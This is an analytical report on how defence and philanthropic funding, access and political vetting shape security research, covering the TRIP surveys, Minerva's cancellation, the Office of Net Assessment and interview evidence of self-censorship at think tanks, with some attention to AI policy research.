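| Policy analysis | 53 | 64 |
| Case studies of current events | 60 | 53 |
| Area studies (research on one region) | 66 | 48 |
| Historical case studies | 54 | 40 |
| Quantitative analysis | 18 | 36 |
| Formal (mathematical) models | 4 | 10 |
| Theoretical analysis | 5 | 7 |

The score for quantitative work doubled, perhaps because trade and development officials are more used to economists. Theory and formal models still scored lowest. Judging by these answers, officials would be more interested in a case study of how the Chinese army buys software than in a model of whether an AI arms race makes war more likely.

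When Avey and Desch asked officials to name research that had been useful, at least six named Thomas Schelling, an economist whose writing on deterrence draws on game theory, the mathematics behind many formal models. Officials evidently can use theory once someone has put it into plain prose and it has had decades to spread. Sean Lynn-Jones, drawing on his experience as a journal editor, similarly argues in *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance* that articles rarely change policy at once, but students read them and some later become officials.

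Avey and Desch also asked for examples of useless research. Many respondents complained about theory, models, statistics or jargon, but a few seemed to object to a conclusion. One official blamed the nuclear winter thesis, that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet, on an "idiot" who wanted to defeat Ronald Reagan's security policy. Another listed *Atomic Obsession*, John Mueller's book arguing that people exaggerate nuclear dangers. These few comments don't establish a pattern, but officials can evidently call research useless because they dislike its conclusion, and a survey that only counts ticked boxes can't distinguish this from other reasons.

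TRIP asked officials why they might look for academic research. About 90% said getting an outside perspective was a very or somewhat important reason, and 80% said the same of finding external support for a policy. Fewer, 72%, said so of evaluating a policy's effects. When asked what kept colleagues from using academic work, 56% called lack of time a very significant obstacle, 45% said the same of abstraction, and only 11% said so of too much quantification. Officials rated think-tank reports, which are shorter and written faster, above academic work. 42% called these reports a very important source of information, compared with 19% for scholarly articles and 7% for academic books.

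In an experiment within the survey, TRIP told each official that 52%, 74% or 93% of international relations experts, a figure assigned at random, had concluded that some policy would benefit the United States. In the three groups, 27%, 56% and 77% of officials respectively said this would make them more likely to support the policy. Avey, Desch, Parajon and colleagues (2022), in *Does Social Science Inform Foreign Policy?*, concluded that scholarly findings can shift officials' views. The officials were predicting their own reactions to an imaginary policy, so the real effect may be smaller. TRIP also didn't tell them how the experts had reached their conclusion, whether they had relied on the same data or who had paid them. If funders had filled a field with like-minded people, a 93% consensus in that field would presumably have persuaded these officials just as well.

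The latest survey, described in *TRIP Policymaker Survey 2022 Report* (Avey, Entringer Garcia Blanes and colleagues, 2023), reached 3,579 people, of whom 291 (about 8%) answered. Of those who gave their past jobs, 38% had held a post at a university and 29% at a think tank or private foundation, so a fair number of the officials who ask for research have worked at the kinds of institutions that produce it. Most wanted university scholars to create new knowledge (89%) and advise informally (76%), while 30% wanted them to participate formally in policymaking.

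All three surveys covered only Americans. Officials who dislike academics probably didn't respond, which is a bigger problem at a response rate of 8% than at 25%. Good Authority's *Measuring what policymakers want from academics* adds that the 2011 respondents came overwhelmingly from the Defense Department and were fairly senior, while scholarship often enters government through junior staff. The surveys also contain almost nothing about AI. In 2022, officials chose the most important foreign policy issues from a list of twelve that didn't include it.

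### From an official's deadline to the next grant application

Suppose a defence ministry official has eight weeks to recommend whether to buy an AI system that identifies vehicles in drone footage. The minister will decide with or without research, so a study that arrives in week ten is no use to the official. She can change the contract, the test conditions and the delivery date, so she asks researchers how often the system mistakes a tractor for a tank. She doesn't ask whether faster targeting would make a border crisis more likely to become a war, because her office couldn't act on the answer.

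Desch describes a real case of the same preference in the Stimson Center's *What the Last Century of Efforts to Bridge the Beltway/Ivory Tower Gap* (2023). In the 1990s the CIA set up a task force of scholars to predict which states would collapse. Using statistical models, the scholars identified infant mortality and trade openness as warning signs, but cautioned that improving either one alone would hardly reduce the risk. An official could therefore use the models to foresee a collapse and still not know how to prevent it. Desch also cites a CIA analyst who said that policymakers want brief, clear answers to questions set by policy, even where the data are poor.

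Some scholars have adapted. fp21's *ISA2023 Roundtable Summary* describes a 2023 conference panel where Matt Malis advised social scientists to focus on causes that someone can intervene in. Jordan Tama described workshops where scholars prepare answers to pressing policy questions, recently on emerging technology. He also said that government gets scholars' advice ad hoc, with no regular process. This presumably favours scholars whom officials already know.

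In the ministry example, an analyst delivers four clear pages on tractors and tanks in week six, and the official calls him again. He is invited to a closed briefing and later receives test data that no other outsider has, which improves his next report. The ministry cites that report. When he applies for his next grant, he lists the briefing and the citation as proof of relevance, while a colleague who spent the same weeks on border crises has no briefing to list. Minerva applicants had to include the "potential implications for national defense" in a white paper of no more than four pages. Contact between the ministry and outside experts is an intended outcome of Australia's project scheme, so the access the analyst gained from his last project also strengthens his next proposal.

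Everyone in this example has behaved well, and the ministry will probably buy a better system. The surveys support the early steps, which concern time and actionable questions. The evidence for the later steps, from access to the next grant, is weaker because it comes from the wording of the calls for proposals. A proper test would need both the successful and unsuccessful applications, with the reviewers' scores.

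### The argument over policy relevance

Stephen Walt, an international relations scholar at Harvard, thinks academics have too little contact with policy. In Pulse Media's *The cult of irrelevance* (2009), a repost of one of his blog entries, he called academia's indifference to practical questions "both regrettable and irresponsible". He argued that society gives professors tenure and a comfortable life, and that they owe it something in return. Desch's explanation, in his book *The Cult of the Irrelevant* (2019), is that social scientists had less to tell decision-makers as they became more concerned with method and with looking like natural scientists.

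Neither argument requires scholars to agree with officials. Walt was clearly not seeking access to officials when he co-wrote a best-selling book that blamed a powerful lobby for America's lavish support of Israel. In *Theory and Policy in International Relations*, he admitted that the book had left the policy largely unchanged and that academic theory, including his own, had had little influence.

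The Cato Institute's *Domestic Bases America's Grand Strategy* argues that scholars do study civil wars, terrorism and counterinsurgency, and that officials ignore them mainly because the two groups disagree. Nuclear weapons are the standard example, as The American Interest's *Why Scholars and Policymakers Disagree* (2017) recounts. In the early 1990s John Mearsheimer argued for a Ukrainian nuclear deterrent while American officials were working hard to prevent one. Kenneth Waltz thought that a nuclear-armed Iran would steady the Middle East. Both men wrote plainly about urgent problems, so officials could not reasonably have called their work too abstract. If officials sometimes call research irrelevant because it opposes current policy, a funder who rewards relevance will support fewer critics of that policy.

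Craig and Ruzicka make the harshest version of this case, using the history of what they call the nonproliferation complex, meaning the agencies, think tanks and university programmes devoted to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most states agreed to forgo nuclear weapons and the nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament. Craig and Ruzicka argue that the complex could not persuade the nuclear powers to disarm, so it turned to keeping nuclear weapons from other states, a goal those powers would fund. When the treaty came up for renewal in 1995, states without nuclear weapons could have threatened to let it lapse unless disarmament began, but the complex backed extending it indefinitely. They believe demanding disarmament would have cost its members their funding. More radical ideas, such as world government or Waltz's acceptance of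 more nuclear states, moved to the fringe.

Craig and Ruzicka infer the motive from the outcome, but the outcome has another possible explanation. Many people in the nonproliferation complex may have believed that losing the Non-Proliferation Treaty would lead to more nuclear weapons. Craig and Ruzicka also think that complete disarmament is impossible without a world government, which partly excuses people who worked on something else. Waltz was not very marginal either, since 69% of the officials who answered Avey and Desch's question knew his theory of how states behave. But he was a famous professor, and a small institute with the same opinion and a grant to renew would have had a harder time.

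### Export controls, procurement and restraint

On AI, the case for relevance is strongest in procurement, because the ministry holds the facts and a scholar who has never seen test results can say little about whether a particular system works. Relevant research can still give an unwelcome answer, since an official can act on "don't buy it". Craig and Ruzicka's complaint applies to cases like the Canadian workshops, where the sponsor has decided beforehand that the armed forces should adopt more AI.

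Export controls are a more mixed case. Researchers who lack customs data, or who don't talk to the people who issue licences, will probably misjudge how chips reach a rival, whether they support the controls or criticise them. But an office that runs controls will mostly want to know where they leak, because it can fix that. It has less reason to ask whether the controls push the rival to build its own chip industry. That question suits a programme like Minerva, which gives grants of at least three years and has no office waiting for the answer, but the Pentagon did not put it on its list.

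Restraint by one's own government is the topic whose relevance is hardest to show. The official calls barely touch it, yet there is some appetite for it among people who follow the subject. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that in a 2026 survey on AI and national security, 96% of respondents agreed that humans should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89% that AI should not autonomously control nuclear command systems. More than a third called the lack of international norms for military use "extremely concerning", a rating no respondent gave to any other risk. The institute's full report, *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), acknowledges support for the survey from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI. An interested funder therefore helped to pay for questions that the defence ministries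 had left out. Near-unanimity about nuclear launch is also weak evidence of support for limits that would deny an army something it wants, such as faster targeting.

Research on restraint also has a timing problem. Until a government decides to negotiate, nobody is asking for a study of how to verify limits on military AI. Once it does, its officials will want the study within weeks, but the work takes years. One respondent to Avey and Desch's survey named Schelling, Hedley Bull and Donald Brennan as useful writers on arms control. All three published their main work on it in the early 1960s, about a decade before the United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to limit their nuclear arsenals.

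## What happened when defence money came and went

Armed forces have started and stopped paying for social research at known dates, so comparing the work before and after each change gives a partial view of what researchers study without a military sponsor. The comparison is rough because wars, elections and academic fashions change along with the money, and there is seldom a similar group of scholars whose funding stayed the same.

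### Bomber bases and revolutions

In 1951 the US Air Force asked RAND to help it choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. It wanted bases that would be cheap to run and close to Soviet targets. Albert Wohlstetter, a mathematical logician in RAND's economics division, came to think that the Air Force was asking the wrong question. He and his colleagues asked how many bombers would survive a Soviet first strike, and calculated that a surprise attack could destroy most of those based overseas before they took off. They recommended basing the bombers in the United States and using foreign airfields mainly for refuelling.

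Parts of the Air Force fought the idea, and the team gave more than ninety briefings on it. In 1953 the Air Force accepted the main points. RAND's contract had made the study possible. It was in effect core funding, since the Air Force paid for a broad programme of research and let RAND reshape the questions it received.

A research institute that depended on Air Force money could therefore tell the Air Force something it didn't want to hear. But Wohlstetter assumed that the country needed a large bomber force, and he wanted to protect it better. A finding that half the bombers were unnecessary would have been a harder test of RAND's independence. RAND's effect on Air Force plans is also uncertain, because bomber commanders were already planning to fly more missions from the United States.

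In 1964 the Army planned to spend up to $6 million on Project Camelot, a study of revolution in poor countries. The Special Operations Research Office, an Army-funded centre at American University in Washington, ran the project and recruited well-known social scientists as advisers. The project was meant to build a model that would predict internal wars and identify what a government could do to prevent them. Critics, including the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, pointed out that this assumed revolution was harmful and the existing government should be protected from it. A scholar who thought that some revolutions were justified, or that American support for a regime had helped to provoke one, had no obvious way to pursue those ideas within the project.

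In 1965 Chilean academics learned that the US Army was behind Project Camelot. The Chilean press and congress protested, and in July the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, cancelled it. Camelot had produced no findings by then, so we can't tell from it whether Army money would have changed any. Horowitz reported that some participants felt freer to do basic research for the Army than they had at their universities. That fits an agenda effect well, because scholars who accept a sponsor's question may never notice a constraint.

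In *Armed with Expertise* (2013), the historian Joy Rohde traces what happened to Army-funded research after the Camelot scandal. Protest drove much of it off campus, but the Army kept buying similar research from private contractors, where students and academic critics rarely saw it. The historian Mark Solovey argues that Camelot led many social scientists to doubt that military-funded research could be neutral. The scandal seems to have changed opinion in universities more than what the Army bought.

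Scholars' ideas can also follow their country's rivalries without any grant. In *Our Enemies and US* (2003), the political scientist Ido Oren described how leading American scholars admired imperial Germany's system of government in the late nineteenth century. Their discipline came to treat it as an autocracy once the two countries were enemies, before the Pentagon existed. Some of what looks like a funder's influence on research about China and AI may likewise come from the rivalry itself, which affects both the funder and the scholar.

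### From the Mansfield Amendments to Minerva

The philosopher Nicholas Evans, in *Save the Minerva Research Initiative*, blames the next break between social science and defence on the Mansfield Amendments of 1969 and 1973. These laws required Pentagon-funded basic research to have a direct or apparent relation to a military function. Much of the research that did not qualify passed to the National Science Foundation, the main civilian funder of basic research, but its budget did not rise by a comparable amount and it could not keep all of the work going. Rohde's history gives more weight to campus protest. The two causes overlapped in time, so it is hard to say how much of the decline was due to the law.

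Defence money returned to the universities in 2008, when the defence secretary, Robert Gates, founded Minerva to fund university research. The United States was fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, and Gates thought officials had made too many mistakes because they knew too little about the countries they were dealing with. Anthropologists were wary of the money, and the American Anthropological Association asked the government to distribute it through civilian agencies with more experience of academic review. The Pentagon partly agreed and let the National Science Foundation run one of the early competitions. A separate network of anthropologists had already asked colleagues to pledge not to work on counterinsurgency.

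David Price, an anthropologist who studies his discipline's dealings with the military, had a more basic objection. He told NPR, in an interview that WGBH carried, that people under occupation know they are occupied and that knowledge of their culture will not reconcile them to it. If Price was right, the research question itself was flawed, as it had been with Camelot. Scholars who agreed with him and stayed away left Minerva's grants to colleagues who were more comfortable with the Pentagon, so the critics also did some of the perspective filtering themselves.

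Over the next decade, Minerva's research moved from how to win over occupied populations to Russian disinformation and the strength of Western alliances. This shift closely followed the Pentagon's concerns, which is fairly good evidence of an agenda effect within one programme. However, many scholars without Pentagon grants also turned to studying Russia after it seized Crimea in 2014.

A National Academies review in 2020 found the research to be of high quality. According to Evans, the reviewers' main recommendation was a better strategy for getting results to the people who could use them. Evans was a grantee writing to save the programme, but WGBH reports a similar verdict on quality. Such a review can assess how well scholars answered their questions, but not whether the Pentagon had left out better ones, which was the anthropologists' complaint.

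Although Minerva had been praised, the Pentagon announced in February 2020 that it was ending the programme, which cost about $15 million a year, "to align more directly with the Department's modernization priorities". Evans attributes the decision to an under secretary who didn't believe in the social sciences. Price summarised it as "Less money for humans, more money for robots." The year before, the Pentagon had tried to disband the JASONs, a group of scientists who had given it independent and sometimes critical technical advice for years. The JASONs moved to the Department of Energy, and Minerva survived. Both had been threatened before anyone in government talked about vetting think tanks for loyalty, so hostility to outside advice can't have originated entirely in 2025.

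### The cuts of March 2025

On 7 March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was "scrapping its social science research portfolio", a total of 91 studies, to concentrate on technologies it considered essential to defence. Applicants to the last Minerva competition had submitted their outlines a little over three months earlier. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Pentagon Makes Cuts To Prioritise Technologies For Future Battlefield* (2025) names ten of the cancelled studies. Most concern climate, migration, food or extremism, and none has AI in its title.

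Eli Berman, who studies fragile states at the University of California, was one of the researchers who lost a grant. His teams had received millions of dollars from Minerva since 2009. In August 2023 the Pentagon gave him three years' funding for "Integrated Deterrence: Episodic Analysis", a game-theoretic model of the fighting between Israel and armed groups in Gaza, but it stopped the funding after eighteen months. Minerva's last call had favoured research that supported the strategy of integrated deterrence, which Berman's title named, but a new administration had since dropped that strategy. A Pentagon spreadsheet listed an executive order on foreign aid as the reason for the cancellation, but did not explain how the order applied to the project.

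These details come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motions for Preliminary Injunction and Provisional Class Certification* (2025). The letter to Berman said that his grant "no longer effectuates" the programme's goals or the Pentagon's priorities. The judge found that officials had probably cancelled such grants in bulk without reviewing each one, and in September 2025 granted a preliminary injunction against the practice that covered only researchers at the University of California.

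Evans, at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, lost three Pentagon projects. In one of them, funded by the Army, his team was studying how predictions about the future of AI, from utopian to dystopian, influence defence policy. He was sent a sentence worded almost the same as Berman's.

Officials probably ended Evans's project as part of a cut to social science as a whole, since a scholar of Gaza received a letter with the same wording. Had his been the only project to end, the cut might have suggested that someone in the Pentagon disliked a study of its own beliefs about AI. The effect on the research agenda is the same under either explanation. The Pentagon kept spending heavily on AI (Evans puts its share of all federal AI funding at more than 80%) but stopped paying for at least one study of whether the forecasts behind such spending were any good.

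### The Office of Net Assessment

Six days after the announcement about social science, Hegseth closed the Office of Net Assessment, an office inside the Pentagon that had some of the same functions. Founded in 1973, it compared American military strength with that of rivals and looked decades ahead. It had about a dozen staff and spent about $20 million a year on research. Andrew Marshall, who ran it until 2015, told his staff that they were there "to inform, not to please". The office sent its findings straight to the Pentagon's leaders to keep other departments from blocking or diluting them.

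CNAS's *The Pentagon's Endangered Brain Trust* (2025) credits the office with recognising China as a future military rival in the 1990s, when most of Washington expected it to become a partner. That was an impressive prediction, but a defender of the office selected it. A fair assessment would also count the predictions that failed, which is difficult because many of the office's reports are secret. Republican critics thought the office wasted money on work outside its mission. Fox News (2025) reported that Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa responded to the closure with "Praise the Lord" and said it would save over $20 million a year.

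In the memo, which Breaking Defense (2025) obtained, Hegseth reassigned the office's staff and cancelled its contracts. He also asked his deputy for a plan to rebuild the office in line with his priorities. The Washington Post reported that October that he had restored it at a lower rank and with less money. But the June list of senior posts from the U.S. Department of Defense (2026) still records both the office and its director's post as abolished in March 2025. Both accounts could be roughly right if the revived office no longer has a director who advises the secretary as one of his principal staff.

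Even under Marshall, the office's influence varied with each defence secretary's priorities and relationship with the director, as the Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025) noted, and was high under Donald Rumsfeld in the early 2000s. Reporting directly to the secretary protected the analysts from rival departments, but not from the secretary himself. On AI, an office like this is most useful when it questions a technology that the leadership has already decided to buy, and a smaller office rebuilt around the secretary's priorities is less likely to do that.

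### Who gets to meet officials

In July 2025 the Pentagon withdrew its speakers from the Aspen Security Forum, citing "the evil of globalism", and began reviewing its participation in all think-tank events. Sean Parnell, its chief spokesman, said the vetting would keep the department from lending its name to organisations that "run counter to the values of this administration". His colleague Kingsley Wilson wrote that officials would not attend events held by groups that promote globalism and hate the president. *DOD reviews participation in all think-tank events after pulling officials from Aspen* (Bertuca, 2025) described the review as a significant departure even from the first Trump administration.

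Researchers who argue that access depends on political agreement usually have to infer it, as Craig and Ruzicka did for nuclear weapons, but here two official spokespeople announced it as policy. Minerva preferred work that supported the defence strategy, a milder form of this requirement that a scholar could meet by choosing a suitable topic. The new test concerned the host's attitude to the president, so a technical seminar on drone software could fail because of its host.

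Hegseth issued detailed rules in September that required officials to get written approval from the Pentagon's public affairs office for almost any event the US government hadn't organised. Exceptions included air shows, parades, some meetings with foreign governments and industry sessions the Pentagon ran. The rules still didn't specify which events were off limits, according to Harici's *Pentagon tightens rules for officials speaking at think tank events*, a summary of Politico's reporting. Some officials had stopped dealing with think tanks while they waited for clearer guidance, and press officers were searching social media for clues. This was self-censorship on the government's side, since officials who can't tell what is forbidden will probably turn down a seminar.

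The ban reached beyond the think tanks that Trump's supporters distrust. The Pentagon also pulled speakers from the Defense News Conference at the last minute, as Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported, and the vetting applied to the conservative Heritage Foundation as well as to Brookings. By April 2026 top officials had again attended some think-tank events, according to The Washington Times (2026), but Hegseth had by then also ended the fellowships that placed officers at think tanks.

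It is harder to tell whether officials applied the test as their spokespeople described it. The Pentagon hasn't published a list of the invitations it received and how it answered them, which outsiders would need to check whether it refused critics of the administration more often than supporters with similar expertise. The spokespeople's statements are still strong evidence of what think tanks had reason to fear, and that fear may be enough to change what some of them write.

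Some analysts continued to criticise the Pentagon in public. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told The Washington Times that he expected a later administration to undo the limits on the press. He was less worried about his own field, saying, "Think tanks, I hate to say it, we don't matter." Jim Townsend of CNAS pointed out that none of the changes was set in law. But journalists can quote only people who agree to talk, so we can learn little from such interviews about how many others kept quiet.

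The Pentagon kept taking outside advice, but from different people. Axios noted in July 2025 that officials were turning from the traditional forums to friendlier outlets such as "War Room", the programme of Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Takshashila Institution's *The Pentagon’s Think Tank Ban Marks a Restructure, not a Severance* argues that the administration was redistributing influence according to loyalty. In June 2026 Hegseth approved a new Defense Policy Board, a committee of outsiders meant to give the Pentagon's leaders independent advice. Robert Lighthizer, Trump's former trade negotiator, chairs it, and its members include the investor Marc Andreessen, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon announces new Defense Policy Board chaired by Robert Lighthizer* (2026). Andreessen's firm invests in AI and defence companies. Earlier boards also had members with business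 interests, but Andreessen can now advise the Pentagon on AI while university scholars with no financial stake must wait for a press officer's approval to have a colonel on a panel.

### AI questions without a sponsor

The cuts of 2025 were small compared with what the Pentagon still spends on research. The Pentagon expected to save $30 million in a year by ending its social science research, about a sixth of RAND's 2025 income from the Pentagon and other national security agencies. The lost money was mostly grants, while contracts continued, so an agency can still pay for research on whether a targeting system works.

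The questions most at risk of going unfunded are those that no single office needs answered. They include Evans's question about where the Pentagon's expectations of AI come from, and the broad ones in Minerva's last call about human expertise and machines. Minerva researchers had also studied how soldiers could work better with AI, which is practical enough that another part of the Pentagon may well pay for it, but a funder for Evans's question is harder to find. Evans adds that some Minerva researchers served on official working groups, including one on whether lethal autonomous weapons would act on the values their makers intended.

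After 1969 scholars could at least apply to the National Science Foundation, but in 2025 the foundation was also cancelling grants by form letter, and the same judge restrained it in June. Berman slowed his research to write new applications. He also let student assistants go and could not take on a postdoctoral fellow. Evans's op-ed mentions no new sponsor for the AI project.

Philanthropies could afford to take over such work. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET alone exceed three years of the Pentagon's expected savings. But a study of how utopian and dystopian predictions about AI influence policy would have to examine predictions that AI-risk donors believe and pay others to spread. Technology companies have a similar problem with the utopian ones. As the buyer, the Pentagon also had a stake in the answer, yet the Army had paid for the study. A philanthropy might do the same, and would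 deserve credit for it.

Nobody can yet measure how the loss of Pentagon grants affected research on AI. The Pentagon cut its grants within weeks of a change of president, while other agencies were cutting theirs, and by early 2026 the United States was at war with Iran. AI was also changing quickly enough to make a project designed in 2023 look dated. If fewer scholars publish on AI and deterrence in 2027, any of these could be the reason. Most academic studies also take years, so much of what appeared in 2026 began with money from before the cuts.

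The injunction may help with part of this problem. It protected researchers according to their employer rather than their subject, so it covered those at the University of California but not people like Evans. If the California researchers got their money back, a scholar could follow both groups for a few years and compare what they studied next. The groups would be small, and few of their members work on AI, but the comparison would be better than any available for 1965 or 1969.

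Academics who still have Pentagon money faced a new condition in 2026. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that two employees were responsible for checking 27,000 research awards for ties to China and other adversaries. *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (Sternstein, 2026) reported that software would now do the screening, including of AI researchers. The checks have a reasonable purpose, and two people plainly couldn't carry them out. Under the rules, an American can't lose a grant just for writing a paper with a scientist in China, and officials have to weigh each person's outside funding and affiliations. David Cattler, who until September 2025 led the agency that screens people for security clearances, said such tools should support human analysts, who can judge context and intent.

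Some academics fear a repeat of the China Initiative, in which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists with fraud and then dropped nearly all the charges. There is no evidence yet that anyone has unfairly lost a grant because of the software. But studies of how the United States and China might jointly limit military AI often need Chinese co-authors, and American researchers who depend on Pentagon grants now have to guess how the software will assess those collaborations.

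## What analysts and funders say in interviews

When an analyst drops a topic or a co-author to avoid trouble with a funder, the decision rarely leaves a written record, and donor lists don't reveal it. Responsible Statecraft (2021) studied the money that think tanks took from funders with a stake in nuclear weapons, and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how the millions had influenced the work, partly because of secrecy and partly because of unconscious bias.

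Interviews can reveal some of what is kept secret, but they are less useful for detecting biases that people don't know they have. Egeland and Pelopidas relied on interviews for *No such thing as a free donation?*, the closest systematic study of how funders affect security research. It covers nuclear weapons policy, so it applies to AI only by analogy.

### Forty-five think tanks and thirteen people

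Egeland and Pelopidas combined the top 40 foreign policy think tanks and the top 40 defence think tanks from a University of Pennsylvania ranking. Many appeared on both lists, so the combined list had 53. They dropped seven that published too little about their donors and one, Transparency International, whose subject they considered too narrow. Most of the remaining 45 are in Europe and the United States, but the sample also includes institutes in China, India, Japan, Russia and South Korea.

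They searched each donor list for companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons systems, and for governments that base their security on nuclear deterrence. In their count, 58% of the think tanks had taken money from such companies, 91% from such governments and 56% from both. They conclude that all 45 had taken money from one or the other, but the percentages imply about 93%, or 42 think tanks. Nine of the 45 belonged to a government or had formal ties to one, which may explain the gap. The gap makes little difference to the argument, and the abstract says "effectively all".

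The 91% is less striking than it looks, because the list of governments includes every member of NATO. A grant from Norway's foreign ministry to study fishing disputes would count. Egeland and Pelopidas included allies because their interviewees suggested that allied money could also discourage criticism of deterrence. The figure for companies is more informative, although Airbus and Boeing also make airliners and may have had other reasons to give. Some sums were small, but CSIS took at least $1.57 million from 11 of these companies in its 2018 fiscal year.

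A survey that finds stakeholder funding at almost every think tank has no comparison group, so it can't show what think tanks would write without the money. The argument therefore depends mostly on the interviews. In 2020 and 2021, Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think-tank staff and four grant managers, of whom two had worked for governments, one for a defence contractor and one for a foundation. They chose some interviewees at random and found others through recommendations. They wanted to identify how influence works and did not claim a representative sample. A frustrated analyst may well recommend other frustrated analysts, so the interviews can't show how common any experience is.

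### What funders want for their money

Many funders do want objective analysis, as Egeland and Pelopidas accept, but their interviewees described four other motives.

Some funders want access to policymakers. One interviewee said that such donors hardly cared about research and wanted "a meeting place or networking hub". Others want prestige. A grant manager at a defence contractor that helps to produce nuclear weapons systems said that supporting think tanks improved the company's brand, and that anyone wanting serious research would read peer-reviewed articles instead.

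Some funders also want to promote an idea. One interviewee used to manage grants for the foreign ministry of a country that has no nuclear weapons but relies on an ally's. The interviewee said the ministry had backed thinkers who favoured cautious, step-by-step arms control because it wanted to keep attention away from the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons.

Some funders also hope that think tanks will come to depend on them and be careful what they say. The contractor's manager hoped recipients would hesitate to contradict the company's interests. The former foreign ministry manager said the ministry's "main deterrent" was its power to refuse future funding to people who had been very disloyal. A third manager, formerly at the defence ministry of a nuclear-armed state, called funding potential critics "a good option" for anyone who wanted to avoid a debate.

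These admissions are fairly strong evidence, because the managers had no obvious reason to make their employers look worse. But they come from three people, and they show what the funders hoped for, which may not be what they got. The motives also differ in how much they threaten research. A company that wants a respectable brand gains little from a think tank that everyone regards as its mouthpiece, so it has some reason to leave the analysts alone, but a ministry that wants to promote one school of arms control has to consider which analysts it funds.

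Funders who speak on the record describe their aims more blandly. Carl Robichaud, a grantmaker at the large American foundation Carnegie Corporation, explained its nuclear programme to Open Philanthropy (2014). Carnegie paid for policy-relevant research, unofficial diplomacy over Iran and North Korea, and the training of the next generation of experts, but not for direct political advocacy. None of this is sinister, but a funder that trains the next generation helps to decide who will be giving expert advice in twenty years, even if it never comments on a report.

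### Cancelled projects and avoided topics

Four of the nine analysts described something close to censorship. A former senior researcher at a top think tank resigned after a director cancelled the researcher's whole project, citing pressure from its main funder. The same donor had earlier forced the cancellation of an event. Another analyst's think tank went bankrupt after its biggest donor, a government, suddenly withdrew its grants. The analyst attributed the withdrawal to the think tank's critical work on deterrence, and said that people who were in the ministry at the time later described the government as embarrassed by that work.

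A third interviewee saw a funder block invited guests from attending an event, and said that colleagues had rewritten drafts to be more conservative. Managers told a fourth, early in their career, to avoid their own specialism because a big funder found it controversial.

Egeland and Pelopidas call censorship rare, although almost half of the analysts they interviewed had a story about it. Most of the stories concern isolated incidents, and the interviewees tended to think that censorship was not the main problem. All of the accounts are anonymous and one-sided, so nobody can ask the funder or the director for another version. An analyst could be wrong about why a project ended but is unlikely to be wrong that it ended.

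The best-documented case comes from historical research that Egeland and Pelopidas cite. In the 1980s, NATO administrators agreed to stall funding for studies of nuclear winter and removed the subject from their list of scientific topics worth sponsoring. This was a pure agenda effect, because the funders blocked useful research while scientists were still unsure how real the danger was.

Self-censorship came up much more often. All but one or two of the nine analysts admitted to it, and all nine thought it a problem for their field. (The count may be inexact because some answers were hard to classify.) When asked whether they had ever avoided a topic because donors or managers would dislike it, one analyst replied "all the time". Another studied disarmament in a nuclear-armed state and avoided the most controversial parts of the subject. A third could discuss the role of capitalism in security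 only within strict limits, because the think tank hoped to attract corporate donors.

It is reasonable to believe analysts who say they have been timid, because people seldom confess to timidity they haven't shown. They mostly describe avoiding topics, and less often changing their wording or conclusions. A reader who checks a think tank's reports for errors would therefore find little evidence of this timidity.

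The clearest suggestion that funding influences conclusions came from an analyst whose think tank ran a series of seminars with a big weapons manufacturer, then published a report recommending that governments buy equipment the manufacturer sold. The analyst believed the company had wanted an expert's endorsement for its sales pitch and got one. As with the CNAS study of drone exports, the recommendation may have been sound. The contractor's grant manager also said that companies sometimes pay experts through public relations agencies to take a position in public. Those payments would not appear in any think tank's accounts.

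Some interviewees thought that the terms of funding protected their independence. One said that having several donors increased intellectual freedom, but another complained that donors with conflicting interests had forced them to water down their arguments to a banal consensus. A third, whose think tank had close ties to its main funder, was somewhat reassured that the funder could not easily withdraw the money. An interviewee with more than 15 years in senior posts said they had kept their integrity and had probably lost donors as a result. Two think tanks with the same donors could therefore give their analysts very different amounts of freedom.

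### Sincere analysts

Think tanks often answer questions about funding by saying that their analysts believe what they write. Pelopidas told the Quincy Institute panel that he doesn't dispute this, because think tanks that know which views their funders expect tend to hire people who already hold them.

This is the perspective filtering that Egeland and Pelopidas give the most weight to, and the foreign ministry's backing of step-by-step thinkers is direct evidence of it. Analysts described the same pressure. One said that all the funders on their topic held broadly the same view, and that nobody would pay for work questioning deterrence. Another thought think tanks had no ideology and would happily defend disarmament if there were much money in it.

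Interviews are not well suited to measuring filtering, though. Egeland and Pelopidas rank it first among the mechanisms, but it is the one their interviewees were least able to observe. Analysts know when they have cut a paragraph, but they may never find out that they got a job because the director liked their outlook. Candidates who were turned down have gone into other work, and nobody interviews them. Egeland and Pelopidas did speak to a few people who had left think tanks over a lack of freedom, but those people had all been hired.

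Researchers have to infer some of the effect of funding from the state of the field. Pelopidas pointed out that the leading think tanks, with a few exceptions, recommend only small adjustments to nuclear arsenals, although the United States and Russia dismantled 80% of theirs between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. Large cuts are therefore possible, but analysts may have other reasons for not proposing them now, such as Russia's war in Ukraine, and thirteen interviews can't separate those reasons from the effect of money.

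Egeland and Pelopidas also left out donors who want to abolish nuclear weapons, because they judged these donors' contributions tiny by comparison. They are probably right about the sums. A grant manager at a progressive foundation told them that supporters of arms control and disarmament were "out-gunned and out-funded". But the omission leaves open whether analysts funded by these donors censor themselves too. Someone at a disarmament institute who came to believe that nuclear weapons keep the peace would presumably also hesitate to publish that view.

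A donor can change a field by leaving it, without objecting to anyone's conclusions. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, one of only two large foundations that supported nuclear policy research, announced that it would stop, citing a lack of impact. Researchers who had relied on it had to find a sponsor among the remaining funders. Egeland and Pelopidas expected arms contractors and governments to gain influence as a result of MacArthur's withdrawal.

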